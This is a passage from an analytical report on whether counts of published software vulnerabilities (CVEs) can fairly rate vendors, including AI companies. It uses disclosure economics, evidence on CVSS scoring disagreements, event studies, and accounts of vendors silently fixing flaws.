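A count of CVEs can also err in the other direction, by including some that may not describe vulnerabilities. In *Confusing Value with Enumeration*, Schloegel, Klischies and colleagues examined 304 papers from the four leading academic security conferences between 2020 and 2024 and traced all 1,803 CVEs that the papers presented as their own discoveries. At least two specialists independently checked the status of each one. They could find no public confirmation or fix for 34% of the CVEs, and the software's developers had explicitly rejected 52 CVEs.

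An unconfirmed flaw may still be real, because some developers ignore reports, abandon their software or don't want to admit a mistake. Academic authors are also unusual among finders, since a CVE helps show reviewers that their work matters, so the 34% shouldn't be applied to CVEs in general. Among the 276,123 CVEs that Schloegel and colleagues examined for comparison, fewer than 1% carried the formal "disputed" label, though the programme had withdrawn about 5%. The problem is probably worst for small open-source projects that are not CNAs. According to Schloegel and colleagues, a CNA of last resort, which covers products with no CNA of their own, can issue a researcher a CVE for such a project with little or no verification.

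Even a count for a past year keeps changing. In *Vulnerability Counts Are a Moving Target*, Jericho tracked how many vulnerabilities disclosed in 2012 were recorded in VulnDB, a commercial database. The count rose from 8,822 in January 2013 to 10,856 nearly eight years later, as staff worked through old change logs and bug trackers. CVE, the free list, had covered only 54% of the original figure. Jericho worked for the company that sold VulnDB and so had an interest in pointing out what CVE missed. But a rater who uses recent data faces the same difficulty, because the newest counts are the least complete.

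### Disagreement about severity

A bare count treats minor and catastrophic flaws alike, so a rater may prefer to weight flaws by severity or count only the serious ones. The usual measure of severity is the CVSS score, which an analyst works out by answering eight standard questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account and whether the victim has to click on something. The CNA and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) have often both scored the same flaw, so their answers can be compared.

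*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, July 2026) made that comparison for 44,180 CVEs up to January 2025. For 73% of the CNAs, the typical CVE differed from the NVD's version on at least one of the eight answers. One different answer can move a flaw into a different severity band.

A flaw in runC, a tool that runs software in isolated containers, shows how raters come to disagree. The NVD and Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, judged the attack to be simple, while SUSE and Red Hat, which sell rival systems, judged it to be complex. Two analysts who had carried out the attack agreed that it was simple but said the attacker first needed full administrator rights inside the container, which none of the four sources had recorded. Zhang and colleagues attribute most such disagreements to descriptions that lack detail, information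 that only the maker has, and ambiguity in the questions. They also argue that some differences are legitimate, since the same flaw can be less dangerous in a product that ships with stronger protections.

The study found little evidence that vendors play down their own flaws. Where the scores differed, being a vendor was associated with a score about 1.2 points higher relative to the NVD's, on the ten-point scale. The statistical model explains only about 12% of the variation, so it is a poor guide to any single vendor's scoring.

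Zhang and colleagues report that agreement between CNAs and the NVD has improved. If one assumes that the NVD accepts a CNA's score whenever it publishes none of its own, the share of CNAs whose score for a typical CVE differed from the NVD's fell from 48% before 2025 to 16% in the period from February 2025 to March 2026. Better descriptions probably account for some of this. But under that assumption, measured agreement also rises when the NVD scores fewer flaws. The NVD had been struggling with a backlog since early 2024, so part of the improvement may simply come from flaws it did not score.

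On 15 April 2026 NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), stopped trying to analyse every CVE. According to NIST (2026), submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and its staff could not keep up even though they processed a record of nearly 42,000 in 2025. Security Boulevard's *NIST to Stop Rating Non-Priority Flaws Due to Volume Increase* (2026) lists the three groups that NIST now prioritises: flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software that a 2021 presidential order classes as critical. Other CVEs still appear in the database, but NIST doesn't routinely add severity scores or lists of affected products to them. It also no longer routinely gives its own score to a flaw that has already been scored by the organisation that assigned its CVE number.

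As a result, the maker's own severity score will more often be the only one, which makes it harder to notice a maker that scores too leniently. Raters also need the lists of affected products to match each flaw to a vendor. Flaws at a young AI company with no government customers could fall outside the priority groups, and the company's count could be too low for that reason alone. The gap is partial, because CNAs can supply product details themselves, and Coalition still matched hundreds of CVEs to OpenClaw in the second quarter.

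### Where counting works

Counts still have advantages that other measures lack. The records are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation without the vendor's permission, and a vendor can dispute a record it thinks is wrong. A test-based rating is harder to check from outside, particularly when the rater withholds some of its attacks, as FAR.AI does for good reasons. Jericho adds that buyers can get an idea of a product's "cost of ownership" from its history of flaws, because every published flaw means an update that someone has to install. A buyer with a small IT department might reasonably prefer a product with fewer updates, whatever the reason for the difference.

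A count of published flaws also favors searching before release. Google's tools blocked more than 20 vulnerabilities in May 2026 before the code reached users, and flaws caught that early never get a CVE. A maker that tests thoroughly before release can therefore find many flaws without raising its count, but further searching in products that people already use raises it.

Engineers can learn more from repeated flaws of one kind than from a total. In recent years, Mozilla received several reports of attacks that escaped Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that confines a hostile web page, by tampering with the templates that the browser's more privileged part uses to build objects. Mozilla stopped fixing these flaws one at a time and changed the design so that the templates are frozen by default. When it later used AI models to search for ways out of the sandbox, their many attempts to use this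 route failed. Google similarly uses the record of past flaws to find parts of Chrome with an unusually high density of bugs, which it rewrites in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors.

These comparisons work because they stay within one company, where the same people search each part of the browser with the same tools and publish by the same rules. If one part has far more flaws than another of similar size, it was most likely badly built. Comparisons between vendors lack this common basis. An outsider could still learn something from a vendor that publishes the same elementary mistake year after year, because although harder searching turns up more examples, it doesn't explain why programmers keep making the mistake.

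### Counts and attacks

A rater could accept every objection so far and still defend counting published flaws by arguing that the count predicts harm. The Google figures that Greig reported seem at first to offer some support. Attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose by two thirds, while monthly disclosures doubled.

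But only about 18 flaws a month are known to be exploited, which is fewer than four in every thousand at January's rate of disclosure and fewer than two in every thousand at August's. The true share is higher because some exploitation goes undetected, though it is probably still small. At the CVE Program's forum, the security specialist Robert Hansen said that the number of published flaws was growing much faster than the number attackers use, and recommended setting priorities by evidence of exploitation. The extra flaws can still be dangerous. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reported that Google's analysts found flaws discovered with AI were more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely on a victim's machine.

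More importantly, these totals cover the whole market, and a rating has to distinguish one vendor from another. To show that counts do this, someone would have to rank vendors by their number of CVEs in one year and check whether attacks on their products followed the same order the next year. They would also have to control for how widely each product is used. Popular products attract both researchers and criminals, so high counts and frequent attacks would go together even if all vendors wrote equally good code.

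Breaches and insurance claims are even less directly related to a vendor's CVE count, because they also depend on what customers do after a flaw becomes public. An insurer could test the link by comparing claims from customers of high-count and low-count vendors, provided both groups of customers install updates equally quickly. Without such a comparison, the only reason to judge an insured customer's risk by a vendor's CVE count is that the link seems plausible.

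How quickly users update may matter more than the number of published flaws. The analysts quoted by Greig think attackers may be using AI mainly to study patches and published details so they can attack people who haven't updated, rather than to find new flaws. Google describes the same danger for Chrome. Because the browser's source code is public, an attacker can read a fix and work out the flaw before the update reaches users. Google takes one or two days to assess and fix a flaw, then test and release the update, and the wait for users to restart the browser can add considerably to the risk.

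A count of a vendor's published flaws therefore doesn't show which customers are still running unpatched software. By the time the CVE for the Claude Code flaw appeared, programmers whose copies had updated automatically were already safe. A company that had switched off automatic updates and ignored the advisory was still exposed, and now any attacker could read about the flaw. Anthropic's CVE count is the same for both, so an insurer trying to judge which customer is more likely to make a claim has to check the software on their machines.

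## When does a penalty on known flaws make a company look less?

A penalty on published flaws makes a company look for them less only if it expects to do better by not knowing about them. Economists have studied that choice for decades, usually for sellers of consumer goods, houses or shares. In their models, the choice depends mainly on what buyers conclude when a seller discloses nothing.

### Why silence can count against a seller

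*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If the seller writes "at least six" on the label, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have got a better price by writing "at least seven". They assume that a box without a label is empty. The seller therefore does best to write the true number.

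In the economic theory of unravelling, the AI company with the fewest flaws publishes its test results to stand out. Buyers infer that every silent company is worse, so the best of the silent companies now has a reason to publish too. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for a salesman who may withhold facts but not misstate them. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when information is being withheld, the buyer should respond with "extreme skepticism", and the salesman should then disclose everything.

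If buyers of AI products assumed that a company with a short list of flaws and no published test results was hiding other flaws, companies wouldn't benefit from secrecy, even under a rating that counts known flaws.

Companies don't act as if buyers reason this way. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which assesses how much the developers of large AI models disclose, found that only 4 of 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release. Companies publish results about their models' abilities more readily because those results help sales, while reports of risks could invite lawsuits. Similarly, *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) reports that where nutrition labels are voluntary, makers of healthier products tend to use them and others often don't.

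Grossman's argument depends on claims that buyers can check. Buyers can count apples, but they may need the prompts themselves to check a company's claim about jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that publishing exact prompts can make misuse easier, and that developers may then train their models on those prompts, which spoils the test. It recommends publishing overall results and showing the detailed evidence only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers. Ordinary buyers would then have to trust those reviewers.

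### Ignorance as cover

A more basic problem is that buyers often don't know whether the seller has counted the apples. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts and other information that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. His answer, as he later explained in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017), is that some sellers have no information and can't prove that they have none, so buyers can't assume the worst about everyone who is silent. A seller with bad news can therefore keep quiet and pass for one with no information.

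The nine companies in the transparency index that didn't both test for risks and report the results are in this position. If one of them publishes no risk results, outsiders can't easily tell whether it ran no tests or withheld results it disliked.

AI companies also have reasons to stay silent that are unrelated to poor safety. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found evidence of a dangerous capability in its own AI system. A public warning lets defenders prepare, but it also suggests to a competitor that the laboratory is ahead, and the competitor may speed up its research. The most advanced laboratories lose most from this, so in the model they withhold warnings more often. Buyers who took silence as a sign of a bad product would therefore sometimes be wrong. However, the model assumes the laboratory has already done its evaluation, so it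 explains why a company might withhold findings but not why it might avoid looking for flaws.

In Dye's later model, a seller caught withholding bad news must compensate buyers in proportion to what they overpaid. Over a wide range of conditions, larger damages lead the seller to disclose less often, because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a product whose seller has said nothing. A fine paid to the government wouldn't have this effect, because buyers would receive none of it. Besides disclosing, a seller can avoid either penalty by never acquiring the information.

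### Paying to find out

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) centres its model on that decision. Each firm sells a different product that will cause some expected harm *h*. The firm doesn't know *h* at first, but can learn it by paying a cost *k*, which varies across firms. Buyers know how harm varies across products, but not the harm from any one product, what it would cost the firm to find out, or whether it has done so. They buy if the product is worth more to them than its price plus the harm they expect. A firm's profit, π(*h*), therefore falls as the harm that buyers expect rises.

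If the law makes firms disclose whatever they learn, buyers know that a silent firm hasn't tested, and they expect average harm from its product. The value of testing to the firm is then:

Value under compulsory disclosure = average of π(*h*) − π(average *h*)

This value is the firm's average profit when everyone knows the harm, minus its profit when nobody does. It is positive because a firm that knows the harm can adjust its price accordingly. If the value is at least *k*, the firm tests.

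If disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes its result only when the harm is lower than buyers expect from a silent firm. Call that expected harm *h*ₙ. The value of testing becomes:

Value under voluntary disclosure = average of [π(*h*) − π(*h*ₙ)], counting every negative result as zero

The zeros represent bad results that the firm does not disclose. Buyers know that some silent firms never tested and others are hiding bad results, so *h*ₙ is higher than average harm.

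Testing is always worth more to a firm when disclosure is voluntary than when it is compulsory. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm can hide a bad result, and a firm that doesn't test earns less because buyers suspect it of hiding one. Under compulsory disclosure, firms can't hide bad results and buyers have no reason to suspect them of it, so fewer firms test.

Polinsky and Shavell give a numerical example in which this effect stops all testing. Nine in ten consumers value a product at 5 and the rest value it at 7. The harm is 4 with a probability of 25% and 6 otherwise. Testing reveals the harm, and it costs half of the firms 0.2 and the other half 1. Under compulsory disclosure, testing is worth 0.175 to a firm, so no firm tests. Under voluntary disclosure it is worth 0.218, so the firms with low costs test and publish favorable results. Total welfare, which is what consumers gain from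 their purchases minus all harm and costs, is 0.163 under the voluntary rule and 0.15 under the compulsory one.

The ranking reverses if the lower harm has a probability of 80%. The low-cost firms then test under either rule, and compulsory disclosure gives higher welfare (0.79 against 0.70) because consumers also learn the bad results. The model therefore doesn't settle which rule is better, but it does show that a disclosure rule can fail because firms choose not to test and so have nothing to disclose.

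Liability for harm changes these results only if it is strict. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less care in making the product than the law requires. In the model, firms take exactly the required care, so they never pay and their reasons for testing and disclosing don't change. A court that treated failure to test as negligent would change this, but the model leaves out that possibility. Under strict liability, the firm pays for all harm, however careful it was. Buyers expect full compensation and stop caring about *h*, so a disclosure rule makes no difference. Firms still have a reason to test because they pay for the harm.

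A government could also require sellers to test. Polinsky and Shavell point out that US rules already do this in a limited way, since bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Regulators seldom know enough to specify every test worth doing, and a seller who can choose the test may choose a crude one. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018) predict that simple pass/fail certificates will dominate when sellers choose the test.

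Economists disagree about how serious the loss of testing is. In an earlier model, from Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), voluntary disclosure leads sellers to investigate too much, because they spend money looking for good news that may do nothing but raise their price. The model supports compulsory disclosure for sellers, and assumes that seller and buyer know equally little before any investigation.

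*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) drops that assumption, and dropping it seems right for software. In the paper's example, a homeowner suspects that there is water under the house. If owners must disclose whatever a surveyor finds, those with strong suspicions avoid hiring one and hope that buyers will assume the house is average. Where the problem can be repaired, these are the houses most worth surveying. A software company whose engineers suspect that an old component has many vulnerabilities has the same reason not to examine it. Mandatory disclosure still does better than voluntary disclosure in the paper's basic model, but voluntary disclosure can do better once sellers are able to make repairs before the sale.

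### An example with a rating

In all these models, buyers are suspicious of silence to the right degree. A count-based rating doesn't penalize silence at all, so a product that nobody has examined gets the best possible score.

Suppose half of all products have a serious flaw, and a maker can't tell whether its own product does without testing it. A product that buyers believe is safe earns its maker 100, and one they know is flawed earns 40. Profit falls in a straight line as buyers think a flaw more likely, so a product they give a 50% chance of a flaw earns 70. For now, testing is free and nobody can repair the flaw.

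In the first case, buyers trust a rating that treats an AI system as safe if no flaws have been disclosed, and the maker must publish what it finds. Without testing, the maker earns 100. With testing, it has an even chance of earning 100 or 40, an average of 70. Testing therefore lowers its expected profit by 30, not counting the cost of the tests.

If buyers are sceptical and disclosure is still compulsory, they know that a silent maker hasn't tested, and its product earns 70. Testing also gives an average of 70. The maker has nothing to lose by testing but nothing to gain either, so even a small cost will put it off. (Polinsky and Shavell's firms gain a little here by adjusting their prices, which the straight line rules out.)

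Now suppose that disclosure is voluntary, buyers are sceptical, and half of the makers test. Out of 100 makers, 25 test and publish a clean result. The other 75 are silent. Of these, 25 have found a flaw and hidden it, and 50 haven't tested. Half of the untested products are also flawed, so two thirds of the silent makers' products are flawed, and a silent maker earns 60. A maker that tests has an even chance of earning 100 or 60, an average of 80. Testing is therefore worth 20, which the formula in Georgiadis's lecture notes, *Module 13*, would also give.

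| How buyers read silence | Must the maker publish? | Profit without testing | Average profit with testing | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As safety | Yes | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| As safety | No | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| With suspicion | Yes | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| With suspicion | No, and half of makers test | 60 | 80 | 20 |

The second row probably describes many AI products that run on the maker's own servers, where silent fixes are easy. If these makers trust their ability to keep flaws secret, a count-based rating gives them no reason to avoid testing, but it should lead them to fix flaws without publishing them. The first row is closer to software that customers install, since an update usually needs an advisory, and to companies that have promised to publish every flaw. These makers can't or won't keep flaws secret, so the rating should lead them to search less.

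In the last row, buyers grow more suspicious of silent makers as more makers test, as in Grossman's unravelling. If almost no makers tested, a silent maker would earn 70 and testing would be worth 15. If all of them tested, buyers would know that every silent maker's product was flawed, so a silent maker would earn only 40 and testing would be worth 30.

### Adding repairs

Companies look for flaws mainly so that they can fix them. Let *L* be the loss that a maker avoids by finding and repairing a flaw, such as refunds, lawsuits and customers who leave after an attack, and let *k* be the cost of testing one product. Half of the products are flawed, so testing saves *L*/2 on average. In the first row of the table, testing pays if:

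70 + *L*/2 − *k* > 100, which means *L* > 60 + 2*k*

The 60 is the penalty for one published flaw. The 2*k* is the cost of finding one, since a maker has to test two products on average. If a test costs 5, the maker will look only for flaws that would cost it more than 70. In the second and third rows the threshold is 10. The penalty therefore stops the maker from looking for flaws that would cost it between 10 and 70, which would otherwise be worth finding.

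This calculation assumes that the penalty remains after the repair, as it does in Coalition's ranking. If buyers treated a repaired product as safe, the 60 would disappear and the threshold would drop to 10.

Judging by Firefox's and Chrome's numbers, AI tools have made searching for flaws much cheaper, but a penalty can still discourage it. Even if testing were free, the threshold in the first row would fall only from 70 to 60, and the penalty would be the maker's only reason not to look.

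Real companies can look for many possible flaws and stop at any point, rather than making a single yes-or-no decision, so the model predicts that they will search less but not stop entirely. It also predicts that they will keep looking for flaws that could ruin them but neglect those that would mostly harm other people.

### How large is the penalty, and who pays for the harm?

The figure of 60 holds only if every buyer follows the rating. If the rating influenced only a tenth of the profit at stake, the penalty would be 6 and the threshold 16, compared with 10 without a penalty. A rating that few customers consult can't reduce search effort much, even if it is badly designed. The reduction could be large if an insurer used the rating to set premiums or a large buyer used it as a cut-off.

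*L* includes only the maker's own losses. Suppose a flaw would cost the maker 50 and its customers another 200. In the first row of the table, the maker doesn't look for it, because 50 is below the threshold of 70. If the maker had to compensate its customers in full, *L* would be 250 and the maker would look. Liability can therefore outweigh a badly designed rating, at least for flaws that do serious and traceable harm. Daughety and Reinganum (2006), in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, similarly find that the choice between compulsory disclosure and liability depends on how much of the harm the firm has to pay for.

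Strict liability can also give a firm a reason to publish bad news. Polinsky and Shavell note that if customers can protect themselves, a firm that pays for the harm wants them to know about the danger. Similarly, a maker that had to pay for attacks on customers who hadn't installed its updates would gain from urging them to install the updates quickly, even if that lowered its rating somewhat.

In Daughety and Reinganum's model, even a small share of buyers who always assume that a product is safe weakens the incentive to disclose. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014) get a similar result in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, where some buyers don't know that a certain kind of harm is possible. Many buyers of AI products have probably never heard of prompt injection, and a rating that doesn't depend on whether anyone has tested for it won't make them more cautious.

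### When outsiders can look too

The models of product risk assume that only the maker can discover its product's risks. This assumption fits a drug company with unpublished trial results better than a chatbot company, because anyone with an account can attack a chatbot. The companies on FAR.AI's leaderboard, for example, couldn't have kept buyers ignorant by declining to test.

Outside testing can encourage a maker's own testing or replace it, depending on whether an attacker or a friendly researcher finds the flaw first. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone else will find and publish the flaw if the maker doesn't look. In the first row of the table, profit without testing falls from 100 to 85, because the maker may suffer the penalty anyway. If the outsider is an attacker and the maker still bears the loss *L*, the threshold for testing drops from 70 to 40. If the outsider is a researcher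 who reports the flaw in time for a repair, the threshold rises to 80, because the maker can repair the flaw without paying to find it.

Rivals may also look for flaws in a company's products. *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) describes firms that test competitors' products to try to get them barred from sale, and shows that testing by a regulator can crowd this out. A count-based rating gives AI companies a similar motive, since a CVE in a rival's product worsens the rival's score, and several of these companies now have the tools to find one.

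The example also assumes that a test has an even chance of a clean result, which fits AI models poorly because a thorough search for jailbreaks almost always finds some. When buyers are sceptical, a company gains from voluntary testing only by publishing a clean result. If 90% of products were flawed instead of 50%, the gain of 20 in the last row would shrink to about 6. Companies would have more reason to test if they could publish a measure on which they can do well without being flawless, such as the cost of finding a jailbreak.

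Outsiders can't see most of what happens on a maker's servers or test models that the maker uses only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers may be reluctant to publish stress tests of their safeguards on such models if the results are poor. In these cases only the maker knows about any flaws it finds, as in Polinsky and Shavell's model.

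Makers can also keep outsiders away from products that are on sale. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools prohibit or discourage the work needed to study their flaws. In the first row of the table, a maker that doesn't test raises its expected profit from 85 to 97 by cutting the chance of outside discovery from 50% to 10%. If the outsiders were friendly, the maker also gives up some free repairs, so blocking them is profitable only when a flaw would cost it less than 60, which is again the size of the penalty. A larger penalty therefore makes it profitable to block researchers who would find more serious flaws.

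*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a developer may be more willing to host outside assessors if their findings stay private, but warns that the developer would then face no public pressure to fix what they found. One of its compromises would let the developer block publication but require it to disclose the purpose and dates of the assessment. Sceptical buyers would then know that the company had been told something, and would no longer put its silence down to ignorance. In the example, a product the company stayed silent about would earn 40 instead of 60, and hosting the assessors would be worth no more to the company than testing under compulsory disclosure.

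## Do software makers hide flaws when disclosure is costly?

The effect of penalizing published flaws depends on the size of the penalty, which economists have tried to measure for ordinary software. Their studies examine how investors react when a flaw becomes public and how much faster the maker then repairs it, but they don't involve ratings.

### What a published flaw costs its maker

Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, ran an event study, which compares a company's share price after some news with the price expected from the movement of the whole market. They collected 147 announcements of flaws in 18 software makers' products from newspapers and CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports. The maker's shares lost about 0.6% on average when the news came out, or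 $0.86 billion per flaw. Losses were larger when the flaw was severe or the maker had no patch ready. In the version published in 2007, small makers and those in competitive markets also lost more.

The result on patches suggests that investors care whether customers can protect themselves. A maker therefore had good reason, if it wanted to protect its share price, to cooperate with the people who found flaws so that the patch and the news came out together. Coalition's formula gives no credit for this cooperation.

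An ordinary CVE costs a software maker far less than 0.6% of its share value. Telang and Wattal studied flaws that made the news two decades ago, when security bugs drew more attention. If each of the 353 security fixes in Chrome's October release had cost Google 0.6%, its shares would have lost almost 90% of their value. The figure also doesn't measure what a maker would save by hiding a flaw, because an event study can't include flaws that never become public, and a hidden flaw that comes out later may do more damage.

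Later event studies have mostly looked at attacks on companies rather than flaws in the products they sell. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (2025) examined 54 incidents that US-listed companies had reported as material, meaning important to investors. The companies' shares fell by an average of 3.07% over a seven-day window. Results varied widely between companies, and the 95% confidence interval for the average fall runs from about 0.5% to 5.6%. Technology companies did no worse than others.

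In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Marechal, Celeny and colleagues doubt that such falls are real across the market as a whole. They studied incidents from 2012 to 2022, and the losses looked highly significant with the usual statistical methods. But these methods overstate how certain the result is, because news of an attack makes a share price more volatile and the prices of different companies tend to move together. After the researchers adjusted for both problems, no significant market-wide effect remained. Telang and Wattal's estimate may have a similar weakness, since share prices within one industry also rise and fall together.

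Even if a fall of 3% is real, it affects the company that was attacked, which is often a customer of the maker whose software had the flaw. Techzoom's white paper *Bug Bounty of Last Resort* (2021) argues that users bear the entire cost of vulnerabilities and cannot measure the risk from undisclosed flaws. Users do not bear the entire cost if investors also mark down the maker's shares. But that markdown comes when the flaw is published, so it partly penalizes the maker for the publication rather than for the harm the flaw causes.

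### What publication does for customers

Publication also has a benefit, which *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) tried to measure by comparing how long makers took to patch flaws before and after the public knew about them. It combined records from CERT and SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerability reports. Once a flaw was public, a maker that hadn't yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. For example, a patch with a 1% chance of release each day would take 100 days on average, while one with a 2.5% chance would take 40.

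Finders choose when to publish, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. The estimate understates the effect of publication if finders mostly publish after losing patience with a slow maker, and overstates it if they tend to publish flaws that are easy to repair. Arora and colleagues also found that makers responded faster to severe flaws, and that a second dataset gave consistent results.

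Competition seems to speed up repairs too. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (Sridhar, Householder and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which makers patched a flaw 1.64 times as fast when other makers' products had the same flaw. The study's researchers think each maker wanted to avoid lagging behind its rivals.

Without the threat of publication, a privately reported flaw can go unanswered or unfixed. *People were not happy when admitting mistakes* (Rivera Pérez, Tjin Tjoen Jin et al., 2026) cites research on organisations with a formal policy for receiving reports, where about half of the reported flaws were still unanswered or unresolved after 90 days. In the paper's own interviews, a product security specialist at a Dutch manufacturer said that once an outsider reports a flaw, "the clock starts ticking", because publication becomes a possibility. Another interviewee said outside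 findings become "a must to fix" even when they disrupt other work.

The pressure therefore comes mainly from publication the maker doesn't control. If a rating led makers to keep outsiders away, customers would lose information about flaws and would probably wait longer for repairs.

### Accounts of hidden flaws

Most of the evidence that software makers hide flaws is testimony, because a flaw fixed in secret leaves no public record that anyone can measure, such as a share price or a patch date.

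The most direct account is *Potential Abuse of Metrics and Economic Value of Metrics*, an undated paper by a large software developer in the archive of US-CERT, formerly the US government's computer emergency team. It says that some vendors were competing publicly on their number of reported bugs. These vendors had "explicitly gagged the third party researchers" they had hired to find those bugs, and had fixed flaws silently. According to the paper, the vendors did repair the critical flaws.

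The developer also says a vendor can lower its published vulnerability count without hiding anything, by not looking for flaws. A vendor that finds 80% of its vulnerabilities itself would cut its count by 80% if it stopped looking, assuming it publishes everything it finds and nobody else finds the same flaws. Its customers would keep using software with all of those flaws.

Neither claim comes with names, dates or documents. The developer also had an interest in discrediting bug counts, since a company with many large products tends to have high counts. The paper compares a grass shack, which has few construction defects, with a 400-unit apartment building. Still, the accusation that vendors gagged researchers they had hired is specific, and a large developer was well placed to hear of it. The paper is decent evidence that some vendors did this, but it doesn't show how many.

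It also describes an office where managers counted open bug reports every Friday at noon. Product managers closed their reports at about 11 and reopened them in the afternoon. Nobody outside the company saw the count, so fear of bad publicity can't explain the behaviour.

Public rankings don't always lead organisations to hide flaws. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) cites a field experiment in which Tang and Whinston publicly ranked organisations by the amount of spam leaving their networks, a sign of neglected security. The listed organisations became less negligent, and so did some unlisted ones. An organisation can't hide spam that lands in other people's inboxes, so it can improve its rank only by cleaning up its machines. A software maker ranked by CVEs could also improve its rank by disclosing fewer flaws.

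One way to hide flaws is to become a CVE Numbering Authority and decline to issue identifiers. The Daily Swig, a security news site, reported that a flaw in vCenter, VMware's tool for managing virtual computers, let attackers read files without logging in. The security team PT Swarm said it had found the flaw and that VMware had patched it silently. VMware confirmed that it had issued no CVE and said its own staff had already found the flaw in 2017 and fixed it. Other researchers confirmed that some versions of vCenter were still vulnerable, and people running those versions could not learn from a CVE that they needed to update.

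VMware's confirmation makes this a documented silent fix. Its motive is less clear, because the company described a general practice and said nothing about protecting its record. In the same article, security researcher Jonathan Leitschuh complained that the Apache Software Foundation had declined to issue CVEs for some of Leitschuh's findings and that no other CNA could overrule it. MITRE replied that the programme was voluntary and that CNAs faced no penalty for declining.

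The programme's current rules address part of Leitschuh's complaint, since another CNA can now issue a CVE identifier for a published flaw when the maker refuses. In the VMware case, these rules could have helped only after outside researchers made the flaw public. Until then, VMware could still have fixed it without a CVE.

Software makers can also reject a flaw report because they honestly disagree with it. Seven of the people Rivera Pérez and colleagues interviewed said they sometimes disagreed with outsiders about whether a flaw was real or how serious it was. At one software company, researchers reported a way to slip commands into a database, but staff couldn't exploit it because another check blocked the attack.

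Some outside researchers inflate the count by filing trivial or mistaken CVEs to build a reputation, according to Asadoorian (2024) in *Why CVEs Are an Incentives Problem*. Asadoorian, who works for a security company, cites a day on which 138 CVEs appeared. According to the researcher who examined them, at least 137 were for things that weren't vulnerabilities. Nobody had contacted the projects' developers first. A maker that buyers judge by its CVE count therefore has a legitimate reason to want control over the CVE identifiers for its products, but that control also lets it keep real flaws off the list.

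### The argument over silent fixes

Makers usually defend silent fixes as safer, since attackers can use an advisory against customers who haven't updated. In 2026 Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, rejected this defence in SecurityWeek's *Silent Patches Don't Stop Attackers*. Once a maker ships a patch, anyone with the right tools can compare the old program with the new one and work out what changed, and AI models have made this easier. Attackers have a strong motive to do so, but an IT administrator with many updates waiting does not, and needs the advisory to decide which to install first. The maker's future engineers may also reintroduce the bug if nobody told them about it.

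Beardsley accepts withholding a vulnerability's details for a few days, or up to a couple of weeks, in two situations. The first is when a product runs on the maker's servers, so customers have nothing to install. The second is when a small group of customers gets automatic updates, so nearly all of them have the patch within hours. In either case, the delay does little harm. The first exception applies to many AI products, but it wouldn't justify Microsoft's decision never to tell customers about the gap in Copilot's audit log, because it covers only a delay.

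A maker can also be open with some customers before others. In June 2026, Broadcom announced that paying customers of its Spring software would get security patches through a private channel before other users. Broadcom says it will still issue CVEs for every supported version. Beardsley worries that well-funded attackers could buy a subscription and study the patches before most users have them.

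This argument is about consequences, and Beardsley gives no figures on how often makers fix flaws silently or why. It does make a silent fix weaker evidence of a guilty motive. A maker may sincerely, if wrongly, believe that silence protects its customers, and it would then fix flaws silently even if nobody rated it.

### What security staff say about reputation

The most detailed evidence on motives comes from Rivera Pérez and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, who interviewed 18 security professionals at 15 organisations between February 2025 and January 2026. Twelve of the organisations ran a coordinated disclosure programme and three did not. Ten of the 15 were Dutch, and ten were large. The researchers asked what people had feared before opening a programme and what happened afterwards.

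| Fear before opening a programme | Interviewees who raised it | Experience with programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Too many reports | 4 | A surge at first, then a manageable flow |
| Poor reports | 4 | Extra work, but outweighed by the useful ones |
| Negative press | 3 | Publication remained sensitive, mainly when no fix was ready |
| Untrustworthy reporters | 2 | Mostly cooperative, with occasional pressure over money or deadlines |
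| Too few staff | 2 | Manageable for large organisations, harder for small ones |
| Having a programme and failing to follow it | 1 | Raised only by an organisation without a programme |

Most of the feared problems turned out to be milder in practice. Only seven interviewees were there when their programme began, so some of the others described their organisation's current worries or colleagues' earlier ones.

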